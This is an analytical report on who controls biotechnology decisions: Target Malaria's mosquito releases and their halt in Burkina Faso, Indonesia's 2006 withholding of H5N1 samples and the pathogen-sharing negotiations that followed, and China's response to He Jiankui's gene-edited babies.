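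Real drives do worse than this because failed copying can make a chromosome resistant. Occasional failures that left the chromosome unchanged would slow the drive only slightly. If copying worked 90% of the time, the drive would pass 99% in ten generations instead of nine. But sometimes the cell closes the cut by joining the loose ends, and changes a few letters of the DNA. The drive can no longer recognise the site, so that chromosome and its descendants are resistant. If the drive harms its carriers, resistant mosquitoes leave more offspring and may replace them.

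Harm to carriers is called a fitness cost. While a drive is rare, most carriers mate with mosquitoes that lack it, and copying doubles the number of offspring that inherit it. The drive can therefore increase as long as its carriers have more than half as many offspring as other mosquitoes. This allows researchers to spread a trait that harms the mosquitoes. Brown, Carter and Gould (2018), in *An Introduction to the Proceedings of the Environmental Release of Engineered Pests*, distinguish drives that would replace a population with a harmless version, such as mosquitoes unable to transmit malaria, from drives that would shrink it, for example by making females sterile.

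Gene drives that shrink mosquito populations have worked in cages. According to News Ghana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* (2026), a drive that sterilises females controlled mosquitoes for a year in large cages designed to mimic natural conditions. In 2020, the same research programme reported that a drive that also produced far more males than females eliminated caged populations without resistance appearing. Wild populations are much larger, so rare mutations that cause resistance have many more chances to arise.

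A gene drive that worked in the wild would spread beyond the country that released it. Brown and colleagues describe the spread of gene drives as "limited by biology, not by national borders". Any of Burkina Faso's six neighbours could refuse a release and still receive the mosquitoes.

### Target Malaria's plan

Target Malaria is a not-for-profit research consortium led by Imperial College London, with core funding from the Gates Foundation. It tested its gene drives in laboratories in Britain and Italy, and since 2012 it has brought in African research institutes. *Operationalizing stakeholder engagement for gene drive research in malaria elimination in Africa* lists partners in Burkina Faso, Mali, Uganda and Ghana. The first three countries together had 11% of the world's malaria cases in 2019, and researchers in Ghana study mosquito ecology. The partner in Burkina Faso is a health research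 institute, the Institut de Recherche en Sciences de la Santé (IRSS), in Bobo-Dioulasso, the country's second-largest city.

The consortium decided to start with mosquitoes that carried no gene drive, releasing sterile males first and then a "male-bias" line whose offspring are mostly male. Gene-drive mosquitoes would come last. Male mosquitoes do not bite. Pare Toe, Barry and colleagues (2021), in *Small-scale release of non-gene drive mosquitoes in Burkina Faso*, write that the early stages were meant to teach the team how modified mosquitoes behave and to give it experience with regulators and communities. The plan was cautious, but it meant asking a village to accept a release that would do nothing for its health. Burkina Faso had about 7.8 million malaria cases and 14,000 deaths a year at the time.

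### How the village of Bana agreed

Free, prior and informed consent is a community's uncoerced agreement, given before an activity starts and with knowledge of the relevant facts. A doctor can ask each patient for consent, but mosquitoes released outdoors reach everyone. Barbosa, Pare Toe and colleagues (2021), in *Engagement and social acceptance in genome editing for human benefit*, report that the World Health Organization recommends individual consent only when researchers collect data from particular people, such as blood samples, and community consent for the release itself. *Proceedings of an expert workshop on community agreement for gene drive research* notes that researchers often have no specific advice on how a community should make the decision or who should express it.

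IRSS therefore spent more than six months working out a procedure with the people of Bana, a farming village of around 130 family compounds about 20 km from Bobo-Dioulasso. Estimates of its population range from 759 to 982. The Bobo founded the village and are its main group, while Mossi and Fulani families count as outsiders however long they have lived there.

1. Researchers held 35 long interviews and 15 group discussions to learn how the village made decisions and whom its people regarded as legitimate leaders.
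2. Villagers and researchers drew up a list of people who could speak for Bana. The researchers checked it with each group, including minorities, and then presented it to a meeting of the whole village for confirmation.
3. They agreed on how to record the decision. Local custom values a person's spoken word, but the researchers needed evidence, and the two sides discussed this at length. They settled on a four-page form with an information sheet and a page for signatures, which the institute's ethics committee approved.
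4. In September 2017 an audit team checked whether people understood the plan well enough to decide.
5. In 2018 four representatives signed the form: the chief, a councillor and two officers of the village development council.
6. In early 2019 the researchers surveyed households to check that people still understood the plan, and asked the representatives to confirm their agreement verbally.

The team explained the science with picture boards and a play, and compiled a glossary of terms that had no direct translation into Dioula, the local language. In its surveys, the share of people who thought that male mosquitoes transmit malaria fell from 78% in 2014 to 10% by 2019. Work with communities and other interested groups took about 23% of the project's budget in Burkina Faso between 2016 and 2020.

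The audit team consisted of two Target Malaria staff from outside Burkina Faso and one independent expert. They found good understanding in Bana but less in Souroukoudingan, a second field site, and among regional and national groups. They also found gaps in the project's analysis of power relations between social levels. The project made changes before asking Bana's representatives to sign.

In the 2019 survey, 143 of 148 respondents agreed to the research in their village. Pare Toe and colleagues report answers from 126 people, of whom only 76 could describe the plan to release males that would have no offspring (they give this as 56%, but it is 60%). The other 50 knew that the mosquitoes were genetically modified. Since only five respondents did not agree, at least 45 of them approved of a release they could not fully describe.

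### The regulator and the 2019 release

The release needed national approval as well as the village's agreement. Under a 2006 law, Burkina Faso's National Biosafety Agency must authorise the release of any modified organism. The agency assessed the risks itself and consulted the public. *Mark-release-recapture experiment in Burkina Faso demonstrates reduced fitness and dispersal* dates its authorisation to 10 August 2018, and the institute's ethics committee gave final permission in January 2019.

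On 1 July 2019 the team released about 6,400 sterile modified males and 8,500 unmodified siblings, then recaptured some to see how long they lived and how far they flew. It was the first release of a genetically modified insect in Africa, and it was not meant to reduce malaria. The village's representatives attended, along with a group that residents had appointed to monitor the work and report back. The modified males were less fit than their siblings and dispersed less well, which was useful to know before designing the next line.

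### What the critics objected to

Some objections concerned consent. In 2019 the ETC Group, which campaigns on new technologies, questioned whether the people who signed could speak for the village and whether they had known enough. The African Centre for Biodiversity, a South African campaign group, complained that communities were serving as "guinea pigs". The project discussed consent with Bana again, and according to Barbosa and colleagues, villagers told the project, the regulator and some journalists that they still agreed.

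Pare Toe and colleagues reply that these critics never mentioned the ethics committee or the regulator's consultation, and suggest that the critics either did not know about such checks or did not trust them. They concede that neither body publishes its findings before a study goes ahead, which gave outsiders little reason to trust the checks.

In a press release on 22 August 2025, the African Centre for Biodiversity (2025) made more serious accusations, alleging that the project had sought consent through "intimidation and fear" and divided communities with false promises. In 2017, however, women, young people and members of minorities had told the project's own auditors that they accepted the representatives. Those interviews cannot be used to rebut complaints about anything that happened later.

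According to Pulselive Kenya's *Why Burkina Faso has shut down Bill Gates-backed anti-malaria project*, the Coalition for Monitoring Biotechnological Activities in Burkina Faso, a group of civil society organisations, called gene drives unpredictable. Its spokesman, Ali Tapsoba, wanted the country to prioritise "safe alternatives". Critics also pointed out that the eggs came from European laboratories, and spoke of scientific neo-colonialism.

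Opponents of gene drives had good reason to object early, when stopping was still easy. Supporters can fairly reply that the mosquitoes released in 2019 had no drive and could not breed, but each stage existed to prepare for the next, and the last would be the hardest to reverse.

### The halt of August 2025

By 2025 the project was ready to release its male-bias line. Target Malaria (2025) states that the biosafety agency authorised the release on 11 July and the environmental agency approved it four days later. A health ethics committee and the communities concerned had also agreed. The first release took place at Souroukoudingan on 11 August. On 18 August the authorities told the team to suspend all its work, and on 22 August the research ministry announced that it had ended the project nationwide. The biosafety agency works under that ministry's technical supervision, so the same part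 of government approved a release and shut down the project within six weeks. APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* (2025) reports that officials had sealed the rooms holding modified mosquitoes and would destroy the remaining samples.

Reports conflict about the government's reasons for stopping the project. Patinvoh (2025) reports in *Burkina* that the ministry's announcement gave none. UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves* (2026), which draws on a report by the science news service SciDev.Net, lists biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty. Limited impact is a weak objection because neither release was designed to reduce malaria. Sovereignty fits better with the country's politics. Captain Ibrahim Traoré took power in a coup in 2022, and his government has revoked the licences of several international organisations.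 AFP's *Burkina stops Gates Foundation's anti-malaria campaign* (2025) described Target Malaria as the latest organisation to come under pressure from the military rulers.

TechNet-21's *Burkina Faso records an exceptional 32% decline in malaria cases in 2025* reports that health facilities recorded 7.3 million cases that year, down from 10.8 million in 2024. Neither the project's small releases nor its closure can explain the fall. The figures somewhat support Tapsoba's preference for other methods, but 7.3 million cases is still a very heavy burden, and one year of clinic records may not reflect a lasting trend.

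Target Malaria has continued its work elsewhere. The Uganda Virus Research Institute is studying the male-bias line in containment, with the approval of two national bodies. The consortium hopes to begin field trials of a gene drive by 2030 in an African country where malaria is common. Nobody has yet released gene-drive mosquitoes.

The argument about who should decide has also continued. In May 2026, the World Health Organization, the African Union's development agency and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) held a workshop in Accra on regulating genetic pest control, attended by about 50 experts from 15 African countries. Ifedayo Adetifa, a former head of Nigeria's disease control agency, wants African countries to assess the evidence themselves, own the data and make the final decision. He has also asked who would pay for harm and how anyone would stop a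 release. Tapsoba wants a moratorium on the research.

### Decisions under the Convention on Biological Diversity

Nearly all governments have negotiated over gene drives in only one forum, the Convention on Biological Diversity, which is the parent treaty of the Cartagena Protocol. In 2017 an expert group under the Convention confirmed that organisms with gene drives are living modified organisms under the Protocol, and warned that existing risk assessment methods might not be adequate for them.

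The main decision on releases, 14/19, dates from November 2018. It called on governments to take a precautionary approach and to consider releasing organisms with engineered gene drives, even for experiments, only under three conditions:

- Someone has carried out a scientifically sound risk assessment of the particular case.
- Measures are in place to avoid or reduce harm.
- Where appropriate, someone has "sought or obtained" the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected, in line with national law.

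This fell short of the moratorium that campaign groups wanted. The wording on consent is also loose, because a government could argue that it had sought a community's consent and then proceed without it. None of the three conditions requires a neighbouring state's agreement.

Later decisions mostly set up ways to gather and assess information. According to Third World Network, a campaign group critical of genetic engineering, decision 15/31 of December 2022 created a regular process for reviewing new developments and an expert group to support it. Gene drives against disease-carrying insects and invasive species were among the group's first subjects. In 2024 the parties to the Cartagena Protocol adopted voluntary guidance on assessing the risks of organisms with gene drives. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research welcomed the guidance in its *Outcome Statement* (2024) as a "valuable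 reference" for regulators and researchers.

Governments still disagreed in 2026 over whether to "adopt" a plan for building capacity and sharing technology or merely "take note" of it. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026), a draft decision that a scientific advisory meeting in Nairobi sent forward on 1 August, uses square brackets to mark wording that governments had not agreed on. The full conference met in Yerevan that October and adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on risk assessment. Campaigners have had no more success outside the Convention. Members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which include governments and conservation groups, rejected a moratorium on genetic engineering, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Reactions as IUCN Congress votes to adopt Policy on Synthetic Biology*.

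### Who could refuse

Bana could refuse the release because Target Malaria had promised not to proceed without the informed agreement of the people directly affected. The law required the regulator to consult the public but did not give the village a veto. An individual could refuse to let researchers collect mosquitoes in their home, but could not opt out of the release. Pare Toe and colleagues write that nobody in the village raised this issue, and that by local custom the group's decision came before the individual's. That custom suits people whose views the group already reflects. The survey is weak evidence about everyone else, because its respondents were mainly heads of household.

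The agreement came well before the release, but it is harder to say how free and informed it was. The project had trained 43 young villagers to collect mosquitoes, and the auditors found that local workers played a critical part in explaining the research to their neighbours, so people connected to the project were among the village's main sources of information about it. Barbosa and colleagues acknowledge that a project that both informs and consults people may appear to have a conflict of interest, though they think researchers must do both to build trust. Pare Toe and Delphine Thizy, who worked on the project, co-wrote both papers, so most of the detailed evidence for the quality of the consent comes from the people who sought it.

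Villagers had a real say in how Bana would give or refuse its agreement, but much less in the research agenda, because the consortium had already chosen to study genetic modification of mosquitoes.

This procedure would be very hard to repeat for a gene drive. It took more than six months of negotiation in one village, and a successful drive would reach thousands of villages that no researcher had visited. Once the drive had spread, those villages could not refuse it, and Bana could not withdraw its agreement. Researchers have studied ways of reversing a drive, but nobody has tested one in the wild.

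Neighbouring countries had no formal say in the 2019 release of sterile male mosquitoes. This was defensible because the males would die within weeks, but the rules would offer little more protection against a gene drive. The Cartagena Protocol's consent procedure covers shipments, not mosquitoes that fly into Mali. For accidental spread, the Protocol requires a government to notify countries that may suffer significant harm, but does not let them forbid the release. Brown and colleagues report a suggestion that local, regional and global groups should each have their own process for taking part. A regional body could give Burkina Faso's neighbours a vote, but the countries would first have to agree on whether one of them could block a method the others wanted.

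The August 2025 halt can look like successful inclusion. Burkina Faso's government had the power to refuse a project run from London with American money, and it did so after local groups campaigned against the project.

The way the government refused is much harder to defend. The ministry overrode communities that had agreed to the release, just after its own agency had approved the work. India's environment minister held hearings before he stopped Bt brinjal and explained his decision at length, whereas Burkina Faso's ministry announced its decision without any comparable public process. The campaigners got the outcome they wanted from a military government that nobody could vote out and that could reverse the decision in the same way. Neither the villagers who supported the project nor the citizens who opposed it had a secure say in the decision.

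## Indonesia's flu viruses and the rules for sharing pathogens

Almost twenty years before Burkina Faso's government stopped a foreign project inside its borders, Indonesia withheld virus samples that foreign laboratories needed. In late 2006 it stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the World Health Organization (WHO) and wanted better access to the resulting vaccines before it would resume. The dispute led to a system in which drug companies give something in return for the viruses they use. A similar dispute is now holding up a much wider pandemic treaty.

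### Why vaccine makers need other countries' samples

Flu viruses change constantly, so a vaccine made from an old strain may give little protection against a new one. Manufacturers depend on a WHO network, now called the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System, to find and share new strains.

1. A national influenza centre tests swabs from patients. In mid-2023 there were 151 such centres in 127 countries, according to WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2023).
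2. The centre sends some of its viruses to one of a few WHO collaborating centres, which compare them with known strains.
3. Experts choose the strains for the next seasonal vaccine. They also pick bird flu strains that manufacturers could use if a pandemic began.
4. Laboratories adapt a chosen strain so that it grows well in production, and manufacturers use it to make vaccine.

The network processes over 12 million samples a year, according to a WHO text reposted in AMSA International's *Six years after COVID-19's global alarm* (2026). A company working alone would need its own laboratories wherever a dangerous strain might appear. For about fifty years, countries sent their viruses without asking for anything in return.

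### Indonesia stops sending H5N1

Indonesia reportedly acted after an Australian company developed a bird flu vaccine from a strain that Indonesia had given to WHO. Fidler (2008) explains in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* that WHO also acknowledged that some users of the network's H5N1 samples had sought patents on modified versions without the consent of the countries that supplied them. Indonesia complained that poor countries gave away their viruses, companies in rich countries turned them into patented products, and the poor countries then could not afford those products.

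Indonesia claimed the samples as its sovereign property. It insisted that nobody use them without its informed consent and that any use bring it some benefit, above all access to vaccines. In February 2007 Reuters reported that Indonesia had also signed a pact on bird flu vaccine with the company Baxter. Indonesia's joint statement with WHO that month did not end the stand-off, nor did an offer of $18 million from the United States and Japan to help six developing countries, including Indonesia, make and stockpile vaccine.

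In May 2007 the World Health Assembly agreed a resolution after last-minute negotiations. It recognised that states have sovereign rights over their biological resources, and asked WHO's director-general to set up a vaccine stockpile, draft standard terms for sharing viruses and commission a report on patents. A working group would have four members from each of WHO's six regions, balanced between industrialised and developing countries. Like all WHO member states, Indonesia had always had a seat in the Assembly, but its complaint got onto the agenda because it withheld the samples.

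Talks in Singapore that July produced no consensus. In September Indonesia shared some samples from two fatal cases in Bali, without giving up its position.

### The charge that it endangered others

*Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* (2007) called Indonesia's refusal to share its virus samples "distressing and potentially dangerous for global public health". H5N1 had hit Indonesia hard, so a strain that spread easily between people might well have appeared there first. Without samples, foreign laboratories could have missed the change, and tests and vaccines would have fallen out of date. Indonesians would probably have been among the first victims.

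According to *Health Diplomacy and the Enduring Relevance of Foreign Policy Interests* (2010), Western governments did not want to set a precedent by giving in to "viral blackmail", and the Indonesian health minister's campaign was partly meant to impress voters at home by standing up to powerful foreigners. The article also calls Indonesia's demands understandable, since it had a material interest in vaccines for its own people.

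The legal charge was weaker. The American delegation told the Assembly that withholding viruses would violate the International Health Regulations, the WHO treaty on reporting outbreaks. But the revised regulations did not come into force until June 2007, and they oblige countries to report "public health information" without expressly mentioning samples. Fidler writes that this duty could be read to include samples, since the treaty would make little sense if countries could withhold the virus itself. It could also be read to exclude them, since an earlier draft listed information and samples separately, so the negotiators knew the difference.

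Indonesia based its argument on the Convention on Biological Diversity, which gives states control over access to genetic resources on their territory. Fidler thinks the Convention was a poor fit because it was meant to stop companies from profiting from plants and other resources that communities had looked after, whereas H5N1 was an invader that everyone hoped to eradicate. His objection weakens Indonesia's claim to own the virus, but it does not address the complaint that the people most exposed to the disease would be the last to get a vaccine.

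Indonesia could have made a safer demand by sending samples for monitoring but forbidding the laboratories to pass them to companies. That would have required it to trust a network that had already let its strain reach a manufacturer, and it would have put less pressure on other governments. No H5N1 pandemic followed, so nobody suffered from the riskier choice, but the Indonesian government could not have known in 2006 that there would be no pandemic.

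### The 2011 framework

The Assembly adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011, four years after the resolution. It covers flu viruses that might cause a human pandemic, and leaves out ordinary seasonal flu. Two standard contracts, called Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTAs), separate monitoring from commercial use in roughly the way Indonesia might have demanded:

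- SMTA 1 applies to laboratories inside the WHO network. They can send viruses to one another, and should not seek patents on them.
- SMTA 2 applies to anyone outside the network who receives the viruses, including companies and universities. Each recipient promises WHO something in return.

Under WHO's *SMTA 2*, a manufacturer of vaccines or antiviral drugs must accept at least two commitments from a list. One option is to donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as the factory produces it. A donation that arrives after richer customers have bought all they want may come too late. Other options include reserving vaccine for WHO at an affordable price and licensing technology to manufacturers in developing countries.

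A company could once avoid these promises by having another laboratory work with the virus for it. In 2019 the Assembly amended the contract to require an SMTA 2 for some indirect uses as well (Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy, *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework for the sharing of influenza viruses*, 2022).

Manufacturers that use the network also pay WHO a combined $28 million a year. By June 2023 WHO had collected $282.9 million, and WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* puts the total at $350 million by 2026. Companies paid 97% to 99% of each year's invoices from 2013 to 2021, though often late. In the eighteen months to June 2023, WHO used the money as follows.

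| Use | Two-year budget, 2022–23 | Spent or committed by June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing countries for a flu pandemic | $30.0 million | $18.3 million |
| Part of this for laboratories and surveillance | $19.4 million | $12.2 million |
| Running the framework | $5.9 million | $2.7 million |

A further $76.7 million was held in reserve for the next flu pandemic. The preparedness money has supported 86 countries, paying for things such as staff training, laboratory checks and drug regulation. Divided equally among them, the whole $350 million would have come to about $4 million each, or less than $300,000 a year. In *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos*, Huvos (2026) accepts that the funds are limited and says they supplement other sources.

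WHO has signed more than 100 SMTA 2s, but only 19 are with manufacturers of pandemic products, and it signed eight of those in 2025. In 2023 WHO estimated that the contracts secured about 10% of future pandemic vaccine output, or more than 420 million doses. Its 2026 estimate is about 11%, or more than 900 million doses. This implies that WHO raised its estimate of world output from roughly 4 billion doses to 8 billion, which accounts for most of the apparent gain, since the share companies promised barely changed.

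No flu pandemic has yet tested the contracts. They bind companies, and a government that wanted the vaccine for its own people could still stop a factory from exporting it.

The framework also has not ensured that countries share viruses. Seven countries reported human infections with animal flu in 2022, and only four of them (57%) sent viruses to the network, compared with 80% the year before. The other three did not necessarily refuse, since some may have lacked a courier or a working laboratory.

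### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The framework covers only flu, so it did not apply to COVID-19. Rich countries vaccinated most of their people while many poor ones waited, which revived Indonesia's complaint on a far larger scale. In May 2025 the Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement but postponed its most contentious part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and 60 must ratify the agreement before it takes effect, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*.

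The agreement already sets a target for the benefits. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to 20% of their vaccines, treatments and diagnostics as they make them (Gazeta News, *Pandemias*, 2026). They would donate at least half of that and reserve the rest for WHO at affordable prices. The annex still has to settle who counts as a participating manufacturer and what would make a company sign.

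African states want companies to sign a contract before they get access to pathogens. In December 2025 more than 80 countries, most of them from the Africa Group and the Group for Equity, proposed draft contracts that would tie access to enforceable benefits from the start. The Group for Equity has 33 members, including Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa. The European Union and other industrialised countries objected to imposing full obligations on every user from the earliest stage of research, whatever the user's purpose. They argued that this would slow science, burden small companies and encourage people to bypass the system.

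*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the models that the Africa Group and the European Union had each proposed by July 2026.

| | Africa Group's federated model | European Union's hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds samples and raw data | The countries that provide them, through national and regional institutions | Existing laboratories and databases, under common rules |
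| How users get access | Through a network of these institutions that WHO coordinates | By several routes with different conditions |
| Main aim | State control and early binding obligations | Flexibility and the widest possible participation |

Both models include binding contracts and a permanent identifier for each sample, which would stay attached to any genetic sequence read from it.

Governments also disagree about when a country must report a pathogen. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Third World Network), reports that many countries, especially developed ones, want a country to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a dangerous pathogen. The European Union fears that governments will otherwise keep quiet. Other countries want to assess the pathogen first, because a virus found in a remote animal population may pose no immediate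 risk to people. Some developed countries also asked for access to pathogens that cause smaller emergencies, without promising any products in return until a pandemic began. A delegate from a developing country answered that without benefits at those earlier stages, "we will not be able to take obligations" to share.

Industry's main complaint is legal uncertainty. IFPMA, the international drug manufacturers' federation, and two other trade associations told WHO that national laws on access were already delaying flu samples. They said that in 2021 one manufacturer lost 40% of its vaccine production capacity because it could not tell whether it was allowed to use the best strain from one country. They named neither the company nor the country, so outsiders cannot easily check the figure. But the example fits the danger that critics saw in 2007, that a rule meant to secure vaccine for poor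 countries can reduce the total supply.

The negotiators missed their first deadline in May 2026, and the Assembly gave them another year. Their ninth round ended in Geneva on 13 November 2026, and they reported "significant progress" but no agreed text, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Three more rounds should follow between January and March 2027, before the Assembly meets in May. The United States, home to several of the largest manufacturers, says its withdrawal from WHO took effect in January 2026.

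### Using a virus without a sample

In 2006 Indonesia could withhold H5N1 by keeping its virus samples in the country. Laboratories now sequence a virus's genetic code and often post the resulting digital sequence data in public databases. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine from a sequence that Chinese scientists had published, without a sample of the virus. The flu framework's contracts apply to physical material, so a company that works only from a downloaded sequence can avoid them.

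The Convention on Biological Diversity launched the Cali Fund in 2025 to invite contributions from large companies that use sequence data from any living thing. The organisers expected about $1 billion a year. By 10 November 2026 the fund had received $10,588 from five small companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* (2026). Governments meeting in Armenia had just postponed the fund's detailed rules until 2028.

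The flu framework raises $28 million a year from a single industry because WHO's network supplies something manufacturers need and its members can set terms for it. The Cali Fund, by contrast, asks for voluntary payments for data that anyone can download. Tracing the users would be hard, because the three main public databases record 34 million downloads a year and only 16% of their sequences list a country of origin.

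Pakistan, speaking for a group of WHO members in November 2026, rejected the idea that companies can just get sequences elsewhere. It said that a sequence being available "somewhere" is not the same as lawful, traceable access under agreed rules, and argued that countries share faster when they can see what they get in return (Cullinan 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

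In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, Love (2026) of Knowledge Ecology International, which campaigns on access to knowledge, supports the aim of fairer access but doubts the method. He argues that a manufacturer can often get the pathogen from another source, and that proving which sequence it used may be technically impossible. He would have governments impose the obligations when they authorise and buy a product. This would be easier to enforce, since no company can avoid the regulator of a market where it sells. But rich countries would hold most of the power, because their markets matter most to manufacturers, and poorer countries would have to trust them to use it on others' behalf.

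### Who could bargain this way again

Indonesia achieved a lot for a single country. Its refusal to share samples forced a negotiation that other governments had avoided, and developing countries now have contracts for vaccine and money for laboratories. Fidler concluded as early as 2008 that the dispute had proved that withholding samples was useful, whatever the law said. Indonesia did not win individual control over its viruses or a guarantee that it would receive a particular number of doses. Its claim of sovereignty also gave the decision to the government, with no separate say for the patients whose samples were withheld.

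Few countries could do the same alone. The virus has to circulate mainly inside their borders, and they need laboratories that can find it and enough control to stop anyone from publishing its sequence. Brazil's laws restricted access to Zika virus samples in 2016, but the virus then reached Puerto Rico, where American government scientists could collect it. *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* (2023) describes the negotiations over Brazil's terms as redundant from that point. A country without a flu laboratory has even less bargaining power, because it may depend on foreigners to identify the viruses infecting its people.

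A bloc is harder for manufacturers to bypass than a single country. If the 80 or so states behind the draft contracts all refused to share viruses without binding promises, a manufacturer would have fewer places to look for a new one. But the states would also be withholding viruses from one another, and a single laboratory could undo much of their leverage by posting the new virus's sequence online. Indonesia now bargains as part of such a bloc, the Group for Equity. Speaking for the group at the November 2026 talks, Indonesia said that no country wanted its response to the next pandemic "to depend on charity".

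## China after the gene-edited babies of 2018

Indonesia could bargain because it held a virus that other countries needed. China's influence comes from having the largest scientific community outside the West, so limits on editing human embryos would have little effect if Chinese researchers ignored them. In 2018 a Chinese researcher ignored such limits, and gene-edited babies were born. The government responded with criminal penalties and closer supervision, while Chinese scholars helped write an international code against the misuse of biology.

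### The 2015 summit

Germline editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, so a resulting child can pass the change on to later generations, while editing a patient's blood cells affects only that patient. In December 2015 the US academies of sciences and medicine, Britain's Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences held a summit in Washington on both kinds of editing.

The US academies had cited Asilomar as a precedent, and two Asilomar participants, David Baltimore and Paul Berg, served on the twelve-member organising committee, with Baltimore as chair. Six members worked in the United States, two each in Britain and China, and one each in Canada and Germany. Two Chinese scientists helped to write the conclusions, whereas nobody from China had helped to write Asilomar's in 1975. Nobody on the committee worked in Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

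The committee's statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), allowed laboratory research on embryos as long as nobody used an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. It called any clinical use of germline editing "irresponsible" until two conditions held:

- Researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness.
- There was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate.

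Regulators would also have to oversee any such use. Baltimore said the committee had declined to use the words "ban" or "moratorium", according to Xconomy's *Gene Edit Summit Leaders Stop Shy Of Call To Ban Germline Changes*. The committee left regulation to each country and asked the academies to create a permanent forum that would include patients, disabled people, faith leaders and members of the public.

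The second condition was the weakest part because the committee did not explain which society had to agree, or who would decide that it had. In early 2017 another committee of the US academies concluded that germline trials "might be permitted" under strict criteria, which it admitted were vague. A researcher who wanted to go ahead could treat such criteria as a checklist and decide for himself whether he had met them.

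### What He Jiankui did

He Jiankui was a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. He had trained at Rice and Stanford before a Chinese recruitment scheme brought him home in 2012. *The untold story of the 'circle of trust' behind the world's first gene-edited babies* (Science, 2019) gives the fullest account of his experiment. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not, and used CRISPR on their embryos to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter immune cells.

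He Jiankui wanted to protect the children from HIV infection later in life, and from the stigma their parents had suffered. The edit was not needed to stop fathers passing the virus to their children, because clinics can reliably wash it from sperm.

*Gene-edited babies* (Wang and Yang, 2019) reviewed the data that He Jiankui presented on the twin girls. Wang and Yang, who both worked on gene editing at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, assumed that the data were true, although no journal had published them. Nana had changes in both copies of the CCR5 gene. Lulu had one normal copy and one that lacked 15 letters of DNA, so HIV could probably still infect her. Neither girl had the natural CCR5 variant that some Europeans carry, so nobody could predict the girls' health from that of people with the variant. Even people with two copies of it can catch some strains of HIV, and mice without the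 gene are more vulnerable to several other viruses.

Wang and Yang also thought that He Jiankui had underestimated the risk that an embryo's cells would not all carry the same edit. A clinic can test only a few cells before it implants an embryo, and the others may be unedited or may carry harmful changes. Of the 19 embryos his team tested, 12 still had normal copies of the gene.

### Consent and ethics review

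The first consent meeting took place on 10 June 2017 and lasted about 50 minutes. He Jiankui and a colleague went through forms with two couples that said the project might produce an "IVF baby naturally immunized against AIDS". According to *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy*, the form had 23 pages of technical language and did not discuss cuts at the wrong place in the genome. *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs* values the fertility treatment, care and allowances offered to each couple at $40,000 and suggests that the money may have clouded their judgement. People who wanted a child and feared discrimination at ordinary clinics would have found such an offer hard to refuse.

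He Jiankui applied to the ethics committee of a private Shenzhen hospital in March 2017. The approval document carried seven signatures. The committee's chair had been a director of his sequencing company, which would have been a conflict of interest even if the document was genuine. The hospital later said that the committee had never met and that it suspected forgery. Investigators from Guangdong province concluded that the ethics documents were fake, according to the National Health Commission's *NHC responds to investigation result of gene edited babies research* (2019). They also found that he had swapped volunteers' blood samples for those of healthy people to evade other rules.

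Eight couples enrolled and one dropped out. Two women became pregnant, and they gave birth to three children.

### The Hong Kong summit and the verdict

He Jiankui had planned to announce the twins' birth after a second international summit, which opened in Hong Kong on 27 November 2018. The day before it opened, MIT Technology Review reported the trial, after its reporter found a description that He Jiankui had posted in an official Chinese registry of clinical trials. He Jiankui then confirmed the birth, and two days later he presented his data at the summit. When an organiser asked whether he understood the principles in the American report and a similar British one, he answered that he had complied with all the criteria.

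Baltimore, who co-chaired the summit, told He Jiankui that there had been "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community". The organisers described the procedure as irresponsible but again declined to call for a moratorium.

Within days, 122 Chinese scientists, some working abroad, condemned He Jiankui's experiment in a letter, which Quartz translates in *More than 100 Chinese scientists have condemned the CRISPR baby experiment*. They called the experiment "crazy" and the ethics approval insufficient, and worried about the children, the human gene pool and the reputation of Chinese biomedicine. The letter asked the authorities to make new laws, investigate the experiment and publish the findings.

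In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019) reports that two colleagues from medical institutes were also sentenced, one to two years in prison and the other to a suspended term of 18 months. All three pleaded guilty to practising medicine illegally.

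Chinese rules already prohibited making babies from edited embryos, but the Library of Congress (2018) found no specific crime. The 2003 ethics guidelines had no penalties, and the rules on assisted reproduction capped a clinic's fine at 30,000 yuan. The court therefore convicted He Jiankui under a law meant for unlicensed doctors and fined him 3 million yuan, a hundred times that maximum.

### New laws and ethics rules

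Legislators passed the laws the scientists had asked for. Since 1 March 2021 it has been a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal, according to Sixth Tone's *Can China's New Criminal Law Deter the Next He Jiankui?*. The maximum sentence is seven years, China Daily reports. Legislators also added limits on genetic research to the new civil code.

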